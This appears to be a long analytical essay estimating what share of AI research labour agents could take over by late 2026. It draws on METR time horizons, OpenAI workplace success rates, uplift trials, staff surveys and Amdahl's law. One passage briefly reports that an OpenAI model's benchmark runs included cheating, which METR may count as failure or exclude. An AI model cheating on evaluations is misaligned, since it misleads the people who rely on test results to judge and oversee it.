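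Naam attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy ones. This is surely part of the explanation, since agents also did worse on METR's messier test tasks. But several other differences could produce a gap even if the work were equally messy.

Some of the requests may have been impossible. Researchers ask for things that can't be done, change their minds, or leave out a detail the agent needs, whereas evaluators try to remove broken tasks from their suites. Naam lists this among the objections he answers. It can have a huge effect on an 80% horizon. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours on feasible tasks and a slope of 0.6, and suppose that some fraction of requests would defeat anyone, whatever their length:

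| Impossible requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7 hours 44 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6 hours 37 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 5 hours 58 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours 33 minutes | None |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its true value. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success however short the tasks are. So a modest number of impossible requests could account for much of a 33-fold ratio. But they can't easily account for the 30-point shortfall in success, because about 40% of requests would have to be impossible to lower the success rate from 77% to 46%, and that seems too many. Unclear requests may explain some more of the shortfall, because a success that would have been unassisted counts as assisted when a researcher supplies a missing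 detail.

Critics have suggested to Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the ratio is 133 when he uses the best model of September 1, but not why it is still 33 when he matches the models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's agents the same way, partly because of the redactions in METR's assessment.

The conversion from ECI scores to hours is less reliable. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, and METR doesn't trust its suite above 16 hours. If we use METR's own results for Sol and assume that OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, the ratio at 80% success would be about 11 if METR counts cheating as failure and about 70 if it leaves out the cheating runs. Sol may not be the model that OpenAI's researchers mostly used, so these numbers only show how uncertain the ratio is when estimated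 from benchmarks.

The most important difference may be whose time METR and OpenAI use to define task length. Kwa and colleagues timed people who knew the field but had no background in the particular task. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, and if its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, they are much shorter than METR's for the same work. If we multiply OpenAI's task lengths by five, the smallest gap METR found between contractors and maintainers on its own code, an agent with Sol's strictest score should finish 45% of the shorter group and 31% of the longer group. The actual figures were 46% and 35%.

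The match is this close partly by luck. Sol's horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 40 hours, the factor of five comes from a small experiment, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what its classifier assumes. Still, the match shows that familiarity alone could produce a gap of the observed size, and that the benchmarks and the workplace records may both be roughly accurate measures of different things.

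If so, the workplace figures are the better ones to compare with researchers' hours, because researchers already know their projects well. Someone who has worked on a project for a year wants to know whether an agent can finish a task that would take her three hours. In October, agents at OpenAI finished such tasks a little less than half the time without the researcher's help, and more often with it.

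### Work that researchers choose to hand over

OpenAI's success rates cover only work that someone chose to give to an agent. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they change what they ask for. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that the rise in success rates from March to October therefore doesn't show by itself how much capability changed.

Better choices of which tasks to delegate could, in principle, explain the entire rise in the shorter group. Suppose agents always succeeded at 60% of one kind of two-to-four-hour task and 10% of another, and never improved. If the easier kind made up 26% of requests in March and 72% in October, overall success would rise from 23% to 46%. But the agents did improve over those months, and researchers may have responded by giving them harder work. Suppose that in March, 80% of requests were routine and agents succeeded at 25% of them, while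 the rest were open-ended and agents succeeded at 15%. If those success rates rose to 60% and 32% by October, but requests were then split evenly between the two kinds, overall success would again rise from 23% to 46%. It would have reached 54% if the mix of requests had stayed the same.

OpenAI has some evidence for the second explanation, since its data and its employees' impressions both indicate that researchers delegated longer and more high-level work over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the longer work, but not for work that is harder at the same length. The published success rates may therefore understate how much the agents improved, but measuring by how much would require a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI could test this by giving its newest agents a sample of the requests from March.

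The same selection makes it hard to estimate the short-horizon share from these records. Many short tasks never reach an agent, because a two-minute fix isn't worth delegating if it takes three minutes to explain. Other tasks stay with people because the agent lacks access to a system, or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Most decisions about what to study never become requests. A list of delegated tasks therefore omits both work that is too small to hand over and work that is too closely tied to the rest of the project.

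We also can't add up the estimated human hours of the delegated tasks and divide by the hours researchers work. Someone who gives agents five four-hour tasks in an eight-hour day has delegated 20 hours of work, or 250% of her time. She would never have done all of it by hand. Some of those tasks are experiments that were worth running only because an agent could do the work.

The records show that bounded tasks of several hours are a real part of AI research, and that dozens of people at OpenAI delegate them to agents. They also show how often agents succeed at such tasks. They don't show what fraction of all research hours these tasks would fill. OpenAI's November data on where researchers direct their effort don't show this either, because they are broken down by research area.

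Anthropic's index of how much research AI performs comes closer, because it starts from the work rather than the requests. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

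A task could therefore enter the sample even if nobody had considered giving it to an agent. But the index sorts tasks by how much AI contributes, not by how long they take. It also depends on what people write down. A bug fix usually leaves a ticket and a code change, while an hour spent wondering whether a result is real may leave no record. If so, the sample contains too little of the work that is hardest to delegate, and the 26% share that Claude led in August is somewhat too high.

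## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

If AI helps with only a tenth of researchers' work, it can't double their productivity. A measured speed-up therefore sets a minimum for the share of work that AI helps with, which can be used to check estimates of that share from interviews and company records.

### From a speed-up to a share of the work

The argument comes from computing. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of a researcher's hours by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − s hours for the unaffected part and s/k hours for the rest, so the overall speed-up S is:

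S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Even if AI took over its part completely, so that s/k fell to zero, she would still have to work the other 1 − s hours. S can therefore be at most 1/(1 − s), which means that:

s ≥ 1 − 1/S

If researchers work twice as fast, AI must be speeding up at least half of their work. If they work ten times as fast, it must be at least nine tenths. The true share has to be larger than this minimum, because people still spend time writing instructions and checking results. For a given k, it is (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k):

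| Overall speed-up | Share if AI's part takes no human time | Share if k = 20 | Share if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | Impossible |

Inferring the share of work AI sped up from a researcher's overall speed-up assumes that she does the same work as before, only faster. In practice, researchers do more of whatever AI makes faster. Thomas Kwa of METR examined this effect at Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) supposes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If she wrote the same code as before, eight times as fast, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.78. But she writes more code than before. The Cobb-Douglas formula, standard in economics, raises each input to a power that reflects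 its importance and multiplies the results. With equal weights for code and everything else, eight times as much code makes her √8, or 2.83, times as productive. We would wrongly infer from the 2.83 that AI had sped up at least 65% of her original hours, when it had sped up only 50%.

Agents that work in parallel with a researcher can cause the same error. Suppose an agent runs extra experiments overnight and the researcher works exactly as she did before. If the experiments make her research 1.5 times as productive, the formula gives AI's share of her work as one third, although the agent hasn't replaced any of it.

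AI can also help with a long task that nobody delegates to it. A researcher might finish a month-long investigation in half the time by asking AI to explain error messages and suggest analyses. By the formula, AI must have affected at least half of the work, but half of the work didn't necessarily consist of tasks she could have delegated.

### METR's trials with open-source developers

The best way to measure a speed-up is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers described each task before starting it, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

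METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The study tested tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February. Unlike in the first trial, tasks took less time with AI, by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

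AI must have affected at least 1 − 1/S of the work, which is the time saved divided by the original time. The central estimates therefore imply that AI affected at least 18% of the returning developers' work and at least 4% of the new developers' work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an analysis by another writer, estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the trial, and 5% to 25% for different kinds of tasks and developers. The overall estimate rose to 20% when the writer chose values that favor AI to test how much the selection of tasks might matter.

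The true speed-up was probably larger than METR measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

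When developers hold back such tasks, the study can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of those hours. The other 40 hours are two 20-hour tasks, which AI would cut to two hours each. AI would reduce her total to 58 hours, a saving of 42%. If she submits only the first 60 hours of work, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer who ran three agents at once for two hours and recorded two hours for each task would report six hours of work after doing only two. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the method unreliable but concluded that newer tools did speed developers up.

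METR tried to solve these problems with a new design in the fall. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe the pilot, in which every participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. They randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

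Participants in this pilot couldn't hold back tasks, none had to work without AI, and time spent waiting for an agent didn't count. But because there was no group without AI, the pilot can't be used to measure how much faster Fable 5 made people compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed on this task, an invented figure, the total speedup would be about 3.6 times. Speeding up a script also gives agents a clear number to improve, and they are especially good at that kind of work. The gain from the newer model is probably smaller on a task such as working out why two experiments disagree.

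### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys can cover all of someone's work, including tasks they would never do without AI, but the answers depend on how people interpret the questions. In a METR survey of engineers and researchers, the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR (2026) had expected speed to increase more than value.

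One reason is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. Kwa describes colleagues at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If an agent takes one hour to do a check that would have taken a researcher eight, she has done it eight times as fast, but she would never have spent eight hours on it. Only the value of the check, not the speedup, is relevant to the share of useful research labor that AI is taking over.

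Respondents may also mistakenly report the speed-up for only part of their work. Suppose a researcher uses agents for half of her work and does that half 12 times as fast. Her overall speed-up is 1.85 if the mix of her work stays the same. If she thinks mainly of the tasks she gave to agents, she may report 12. Anyone who then used 12 as her overall speed-up in Amdahl's formula would conclude that AI had affected at least 92% of her work, when it had affected only 50%.

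The uplift that Anthropic's staff report from AI has risen quickly. LessWrong user wunan quotes a discussion of an early survey of the company's heaviest AI users, in which the median answer was a twofold uplift and the mean was over threefold. Kwa gives a median of fourfold for March 2026. Cotra says that by the fall, staff were informally reporting about a 12-fold uplift with internal models.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. To compare this with the March figure, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress depends on labor to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, four times the labor would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is more than Anthropic reported. If "well short" meant a factor of 1.5, labor uplift would have been a factor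 of about 2.1, roughly half of what the staff reported.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the fourfold figure very unlikely if taken at face value. A true fourfold uplift would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, without AI, did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Few people can judge such a comparison from memory. METR (2026) also criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

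Exaggeration affects the implied minimum share less when the reported speed-up is high. If a reported 12-fold speed-up is really sixfold, the minimum share falls from 92% to 83%. If a reported twofold speed-up is really 1.2-fold, it falls from 50% to 17%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up a whole research organization comes from an assessment that METR published on November 5, 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI, but it didn't time anyone's work.

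Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

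METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

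Unreleased models affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the data from public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That interpretation is hard to defend once recent internal models are included.

Anthropic's own estimates had been close to two as well. The company said publicly in August that the acceleration hadn't reached a factor of two. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR therefore considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning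 threshold.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models isn't the cause, but believes other factors contributed in late 2025. Outsiders are least able to check these explanations, because METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark trend is public, but it doesn't show its cause. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

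*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers. If AI is best at improving models on problems that a program can score, such as competition mathematics, progress on everything else may have accelerated less.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra, who wasn't involved in METR's assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. She describes a model's capabilities in terms of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, but researchers improve only the algorithms.

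Cotra's first step can be written out by setting the old rate of algorithmic progress to 1. If training compute grows r times as fast as that, total growth used to be 1 + r, and doubling it gives 2 + 2r. Training compute still supplies r, which leaves 2 + r for the algorithms. Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast therefore corresponds to an r of between 0.5 and 1. She widens that estimate to between 2 and 3 times because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

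Developing better algorithms requires experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas) matter equally, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labor has to increase fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it.

She then adjusts for faster progress using up the easier discoveries sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She thinks the labor uplift needed after several months at that pace may be about ten, though she calls the number very uncertain. An uplift of ten means that researchers get ten days of work done each day. This is more than Anthropic could get from ten times as many people, since large teams have to coordinate.

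Cotra finds it striking that the staff's figure of about 12 is so close to hers. I give the agreement little weight because her calculation would also fit reports of six or 20, and the staff's estimates are the kind of evidence that METR has repeatedly found unreliable. The two figures may also not be independent, since Lorica reports that METR's team reviewed employee surveys.

The result depends heavily on the relative weights of labor and computing power. If labor has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress takes 4.8 times the labor instead of 9 times. The result also depends on whether computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that it probably didn't. If AI lets researchers prepare three times as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them three times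 the computing power.

With Greenblatt's weights, tripling both labor and computing power gives 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3, so a threefold labor uplift is then enough to triple the pace. The weights also imply that AI labor would account for only 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, and added computing power for most of the rest. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use the same machines for a different purpose.

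Public spending figures don't show whether Tadepalli's reading is right either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers, and spending was already growing rapidly during the period METR used for comparison. The figures would support Tadepalli's reading only if they showed that compute for experiments had grown faster than before.

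The table below applies Cotra's method to the range of METR's estimates, with AI causing 80% of the acceleration and r between 0.5 and 1. It leaves out her adjustment for harder discoveries. The last two columns use Tadepalli's assumption that experiment compute rises in proportion to labor.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Labor uplift, compute on old trend | Smallest share of work affected | Labor uplift, compute rises with labor | Smallest share of work affected |
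|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.25 to 1.35 | 20% to 26% | 1.1 to 1.2 | 11% to 14% |
| 1.4 times | 2.2 to 2.7 | 54% to 63% | 1.5 to 1.6 | 32% to 39% |
| 1.9 times | 4.3 to 6.0 | 77% to 83% | 2.1 to 2.4 | 52% to 59% |
| 2.9 times | 10.8 to 16.3 | 91% to 94% | 3.3 to 4.0 | 70% to 75% |

The truth is probably between the two assumptions. Anthropic would want to run more experiments if they took less work to prepare, but it would have to buy more chips or take computing power away from training and customers. Even so, METR's central estimate is hard to explain if AI speeds up only a small part of the work, unless most of the benefit comes from work that people wouldn't have done before.

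### Shares of work affected by AI

Kwa's estimate from code output falls in the same region. Some AI-written code is longer than it needs to be, and AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is a labor uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the modeling. These are the smallest shares that the main estimates would imply:

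| Estimate | Labor speed-up | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | None |
| METR's trial, late 2025, returning developers | 1.22 | 18% |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
| Kwa, Anthropic, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Cotra, Anthropic, fall 2026 | About 10 | 90% |
| Anthropic staff, fall 2026 | About 12 | 92% |

These rows describe different people doing different work, so they don't form a trend. The tenfold estimate is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index of how much research AI performs. In August, AI led or collaborated on a little more than 90% of the work, including 26% that it led. If it had no part in the rest, the uplift could be at most about ten, and only if the work AI was involved in took people no time. But people still supervised the work that AI led and did part of the collaborative work. An uplift of 2.5 would be much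 easier to explain. If the work that AI led took no human time, people would have to do the collaborative work only about twice as fast as before.

Cotra's estimate could still be right, because it is for a few months later and AI's role was expanding quickly. People may also have gained a lot from work they would never have done by hand. This possibility also makes the shares in the table less certain. In a model like Kwa's, if AI makes part of the work 20 times as fast and people do much more of that work as a result, speeding up 77% of the original hours could produce a tenfold uplift, and speeding up only 46% could produce a fourfold one.

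These percentages don't measure the short-horizon share of work, even if the speed-ups behind them are exactly right. Three teams could each double their speed with AI in different ways. The first hands AI the short tasks that used to fill half its hours, and the rest of its work is long. The second spends all its time on a single long investigation and consults AI at every step. The third spends 90% of its hours on short tasks, but AI can do only some of them. Amdahl's formula gives all three teams a minimum of 50%, although their short-horizon shares are 50%, zero and 90%.

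To estimate from a speed-up how much of the work consists of short tasks, we would have to know which tasks AI saved time on. If nearly all the savings came from bounded tasks under four hours that people would have done anyway, a labor uplift of 2.5 would mean that such tasks make up at least 60% of the work. METR's trials recorded how long people took on each task with and without AI. A larger trial could sort the savings by task length, but it would need researchers willing to do some of their work without AI.

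## Calculating the share from task lengths and success rates

We can also estimate how much research labor AI could take over by starting from individual tasks. We estimate how many hours researchers spend on tasks of each length, multiply by how often AI succeeds at them, add up the results, and subtract the time people spend delegating. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa warned against skipping most of this calculation and treating an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task it can take over. The size of the resulting error depends on how much time delegation takes.

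### When delegating a task saves time

Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours. She spends b hours briefing an agent and v hours checking its result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, she does the task by hand. On average, delegating the task takes her this many hours:

b + v + (1 − p) × t

That is less than t only if:

p > (b + v) / t

The break-even rule is that the success rate must be higher than the time spent on briefing and checking divided by the task's length.

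If a three-hour task needs an hour of briefing and checking, delegating it saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of about this length without help. At that rate, delegating takes an average of 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.62 hours, which saves 0.38 hours, or 13%. At the 23% success rate that EconoTimes gives for March, delegating would have lost the researcher an average of 19 minutes.

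By the same rule, a ten-minute fix that takes ten minutes to explain and check is never worth delegating, however good the agent is.

The calculation so far assumes that she notices every failure. Suppose checking misses a fraction m of them, and each missed failure later costs d hours more than doing the task by hand would have. The average saving becomes:

p × t − b − v − (1 − p) × m × d

If she misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure adds seven hours, she loses the 23 minutes she would have saved on the three-hour task. Another half hour of checking would also use up that saving, so she can't check much more carefully.

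The three-hour task would need the 98% success rate that Kwa considers necessary for some work if m × d were 97 hours, for example if half of all failures went unnoticed and each of those wasted nearly five weeks of work. An error in an evaluation could plausibly do that much damage if it led a team to spend a month training the wrong model. It would also be hard to show that an agent was reliable enough for such work. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

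The calculation is too pessimistic in another respect, because a failed attempt is rarely worthless. Suppose the researcher can fix half of the failed attempts in half an hour each and has to redo only the other half. Delegating the three-hour task then takes her 1.95 hours on average, so she saves 35% of her time instead of 13%.

### From one task to a hundred hours

To calculate a share, we also need to know how research hours divide among tasks of different lengths. Nobody has published this, so the distribution below is only an illustration. It puts 54 of every 100 hours into tasks that take a working day or less, because 54% is the middle of the rough 30% to 78% range estimated earlier from researchers' activities. Another 20 hours go into work that doesn't form bounded tasks, such as choosing what to study.

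The benchmark success rates come from METR's curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, using its strictest score (a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours) and a slope of 0.6. The workplace rates come from a curve through OpenAI's two October figures. Those figures cover only tasks of two to eight hours, so the workplace rates for other lengths are extrapolations.

| Task length | Hours out of 100 | Benchmark success rate | Workplace success rate |
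|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 89% | 63% |
| 3 hours | 18 | 76% | 45% |
| 6 hours | 16 | 63% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 14 | 43% | 21% |
| 40 hours | 12 | 25% | 13% |
| Not a bounded task | 20 | Counted as 0% | Counted as 0% |

Multiplying the hours by the success rates gives the amount of work AI finishes. Calculating the labor saved takes three more assumptions: briefing the AI and checking its work take 15 minutes plus a quarter of the task's length (one hour for a three-hour task), the researcher redoes every failure by hand, and the researcher delegates only tasks that meet the break-even rule.

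| Success rates used | Hours of work AI finishes | Hours of labor saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% benchmark horizon as a cut-off (always succeeds below it, never above) | 54 | 29 |
| Full benchmark curve | 51 | 20 |
| Workplace success rates | 32 | 4 |

The same 100 hours of research could therefore yield 54% or 4%. The 54 hours are the short-horizon share for a limit of 11.3 hours. The full benchmark curve gives almost the same amount of finished work, partly by luck. The cut-off includes 12 hours of short tasks that the agent would fail, but leaves out nine hours of longer tasks that it would finish. The two errors no longer cancel when we count labor saved, because every failure uses up briefing and checking time.

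With the workplace rates, only the one-hour, three-hour and six-hour tasks are worth delegating. Even on these the success rates are barely above the break-even point, so small changes to the other assumptions have a large effect:

| Change to the workplace calculation | Hours of labor saved |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Tasks of a day or less fill 30 hours instead of 54 | 2 |
| Tasks of a day or less fill 78 hours instead of 54 | 6 |
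| Briefing and checking take half as long | 15 |
| Benchmark success rates replace workplace rates | 20 |
| Half of failures need only a correction lasting a sixth of the task's length | 21 |

The labor saved depends most on how often the agent fails and how much work each failure causes, then on the time spent on briefing and checking, and least on the mix of task lengths. For the amount of work AI finishes, however, the mix matters about as much as the choice of success curve. Increasing the hours in tasks of a day or less from 30 to 78 raises the work finished from 22 to 42 hours. Replacing workplace success rates with benchmark ones raises it from 32 to 51 hours.

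The last row of the table is probably more realistic than the first, since more than half of agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved an intervention. In the last row, agents finish 34% of six-hour tasks alone and another 33% after a correction, so about half of their successes involve help. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the interventions take. If a typical correction took half as long as the task, the saving would be much smaller.

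Saving 21 of 100 hours would make a researcher about 1.27 times as fast by Amdahl's law. That is far below Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for labor uplift at Anthropic, which would require saving 60 hours. Even if briefing and checking took no time, agents that matched the full benchmark curve would save only 51 hours. The two figures cover different companies and agents, but the calculation also omits some of AI's benefits, such as advice on tasks that a researcher does herself and extra experiments that she runs only because agents make them easy to run.

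Measuring total human time directly, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, would avoid having to estimate each input. METR could repeat the pilot with tasks of different lengths and a group that works without AI to measure how much human time delegating to AI saves at each length.

### How exact is the horizon?

The benchmark inputs are uncertain too. The confidence interval for Sol's strictest 50% horizon runs from 5 to 40 hours. Across that interval, the full curve gives 41 to 65 hours of work finished by AI in the example. Using the horizon as a cut-off widens the range to between 38 and at least 68 hours, because a whole group of tasks switches from failure to success when the horizon passes their length.

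Smaller errors in the horizon have little effect on the result if we use the full curve. METR (2026) lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting. Lowering Sol's horizon by a further 20% would reduce the work AI finishes in the example only from 51 hours to 48.

The small number of test tasks is a more serious problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how people interpret the measurements, points out that METR's original suite had 14 tasks estimated to take one to four hours, although the best models' horizons passed through that range in 2025. In the illustrative distribution, one-hour and three-hour tasks take up 30 of the 100 research hours. A suite could estimate an agent's horizon roughly correctly and still give poor estimates of its success rate on the tasks that take up most of a researcher's day.

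Kwa also notes that METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit success on short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at long tasks, the fitted curve may flatten and lower the agent's 80% horizon, even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task.

### What if success hardly depends on length?

All these calculations assume that AI does much worse on long tasks than on short ones. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relationship between task length and AI's success rate across a broad range of paid work. If the success rate falls steeply with task length, AI quickly goes from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which is the crashing wave of the title. If the rate falls gently, AI improves gradually on tasks of every length, which is the rising tide.

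The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with the tasks in the occupational database O\*NET and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and had five of 41 models respond to each example. People with experience of the job estimated how long the work would take and rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits. The study covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings.

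On average, 60% of responses were acceptable without edits. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) fell by only 0.27. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to Kwa and colleagues' data and got a fall of 1.08. The table shows what each slope would do to a success rate of 60%:

| Source of the slope | Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | Success rate falls from 60% to |
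|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.27 | 53% |
| Kwa and colleagues' data, as fitted by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| OpenAI's workplace figures, October 2026 | 1.5 | 25% |
| A single agent with a METR slope of 0.6 | 2.0 | 17% |

The second slope is gentler than the fourth probably because it pools models of very different ability, which blurs the curve.

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the gap. Leaving out the shortest tasks in Kwa and colleagues' data changed the slope for those data only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the estimated task lengths could flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Separate curves for each model were also mostly flat. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more, since their tasks often have no single right answer, while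 METR's mostly do.

The study's design may also hide some of the difficulty of long tasks. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed and asked for an answer of no more than 700 words. The models couldn't open files, run experiments or discover halfway through that their approach was wrong. Week-long programming tasks rarely end in a 700-word answer, so the long tasks in this study are probably unlike those in AI research. Computer and mathematical occupations had almost the same gentle slope (0.29) as the full sample, but their tasks were tested under the same conditions.

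Task length may also be only weakly related to success in more realistic software work. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for hours of work, and Kwa doesn't know why it makes no difference. OpenAI's own research tasks look more like METR's, though two success rates are very little evidence for a slope. That slope also became gentler between March and October, falling from about 2.3 to 1.5.

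A horizon is almost meaningless as a cut-off when the curve is very flat. With a slope of 0.27, the 80% horizon is about 136,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeded half the time at 100-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than three seconds.

A small change in success rates can move such a cut-off a long way, as the study's two versions show. In the first version, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of spring 2024 succeeded about half the time at tasks of three to four hours. In the revised version, which uses more data, they estimated that the same models succeeded 60% of the time at tasks of about an hour and a half. Extending the flat curve from there to 50% gives a horizon of tens of hours, yet the success rate at three to four hours rose by only about seven percentage points between the versions. The revised study also finds that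 the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while success rates rise by just eight to ten points a year. The researchers prefer to track success rates for this reason.

A flat curve changes which tasks AI saves time on more than it changes the total. With the average curve of Mertens and colleagues and the original briefing and checking times, AI saves 18 of the 100 illustrative hours, close to the 20 it saves with the benchmark curve. But 40% of that saving comes from tasks longer than a day, compared with 11% with the benchmark curve. Limiting AI to tasks of a day or less would therefore give up much more of the time saved if success barely depended on length.

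Whether delegating saves time also depends on the quality required. In the study, 60% of the responses were at least minimally sufficient, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and only 27% were better. For the three-hour task with an hour of overhead, the break-even success rate is 33%, so delegating would save time for a researcher who needed average work but not for one who needed superior work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

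### Splitting long projects into short tasks

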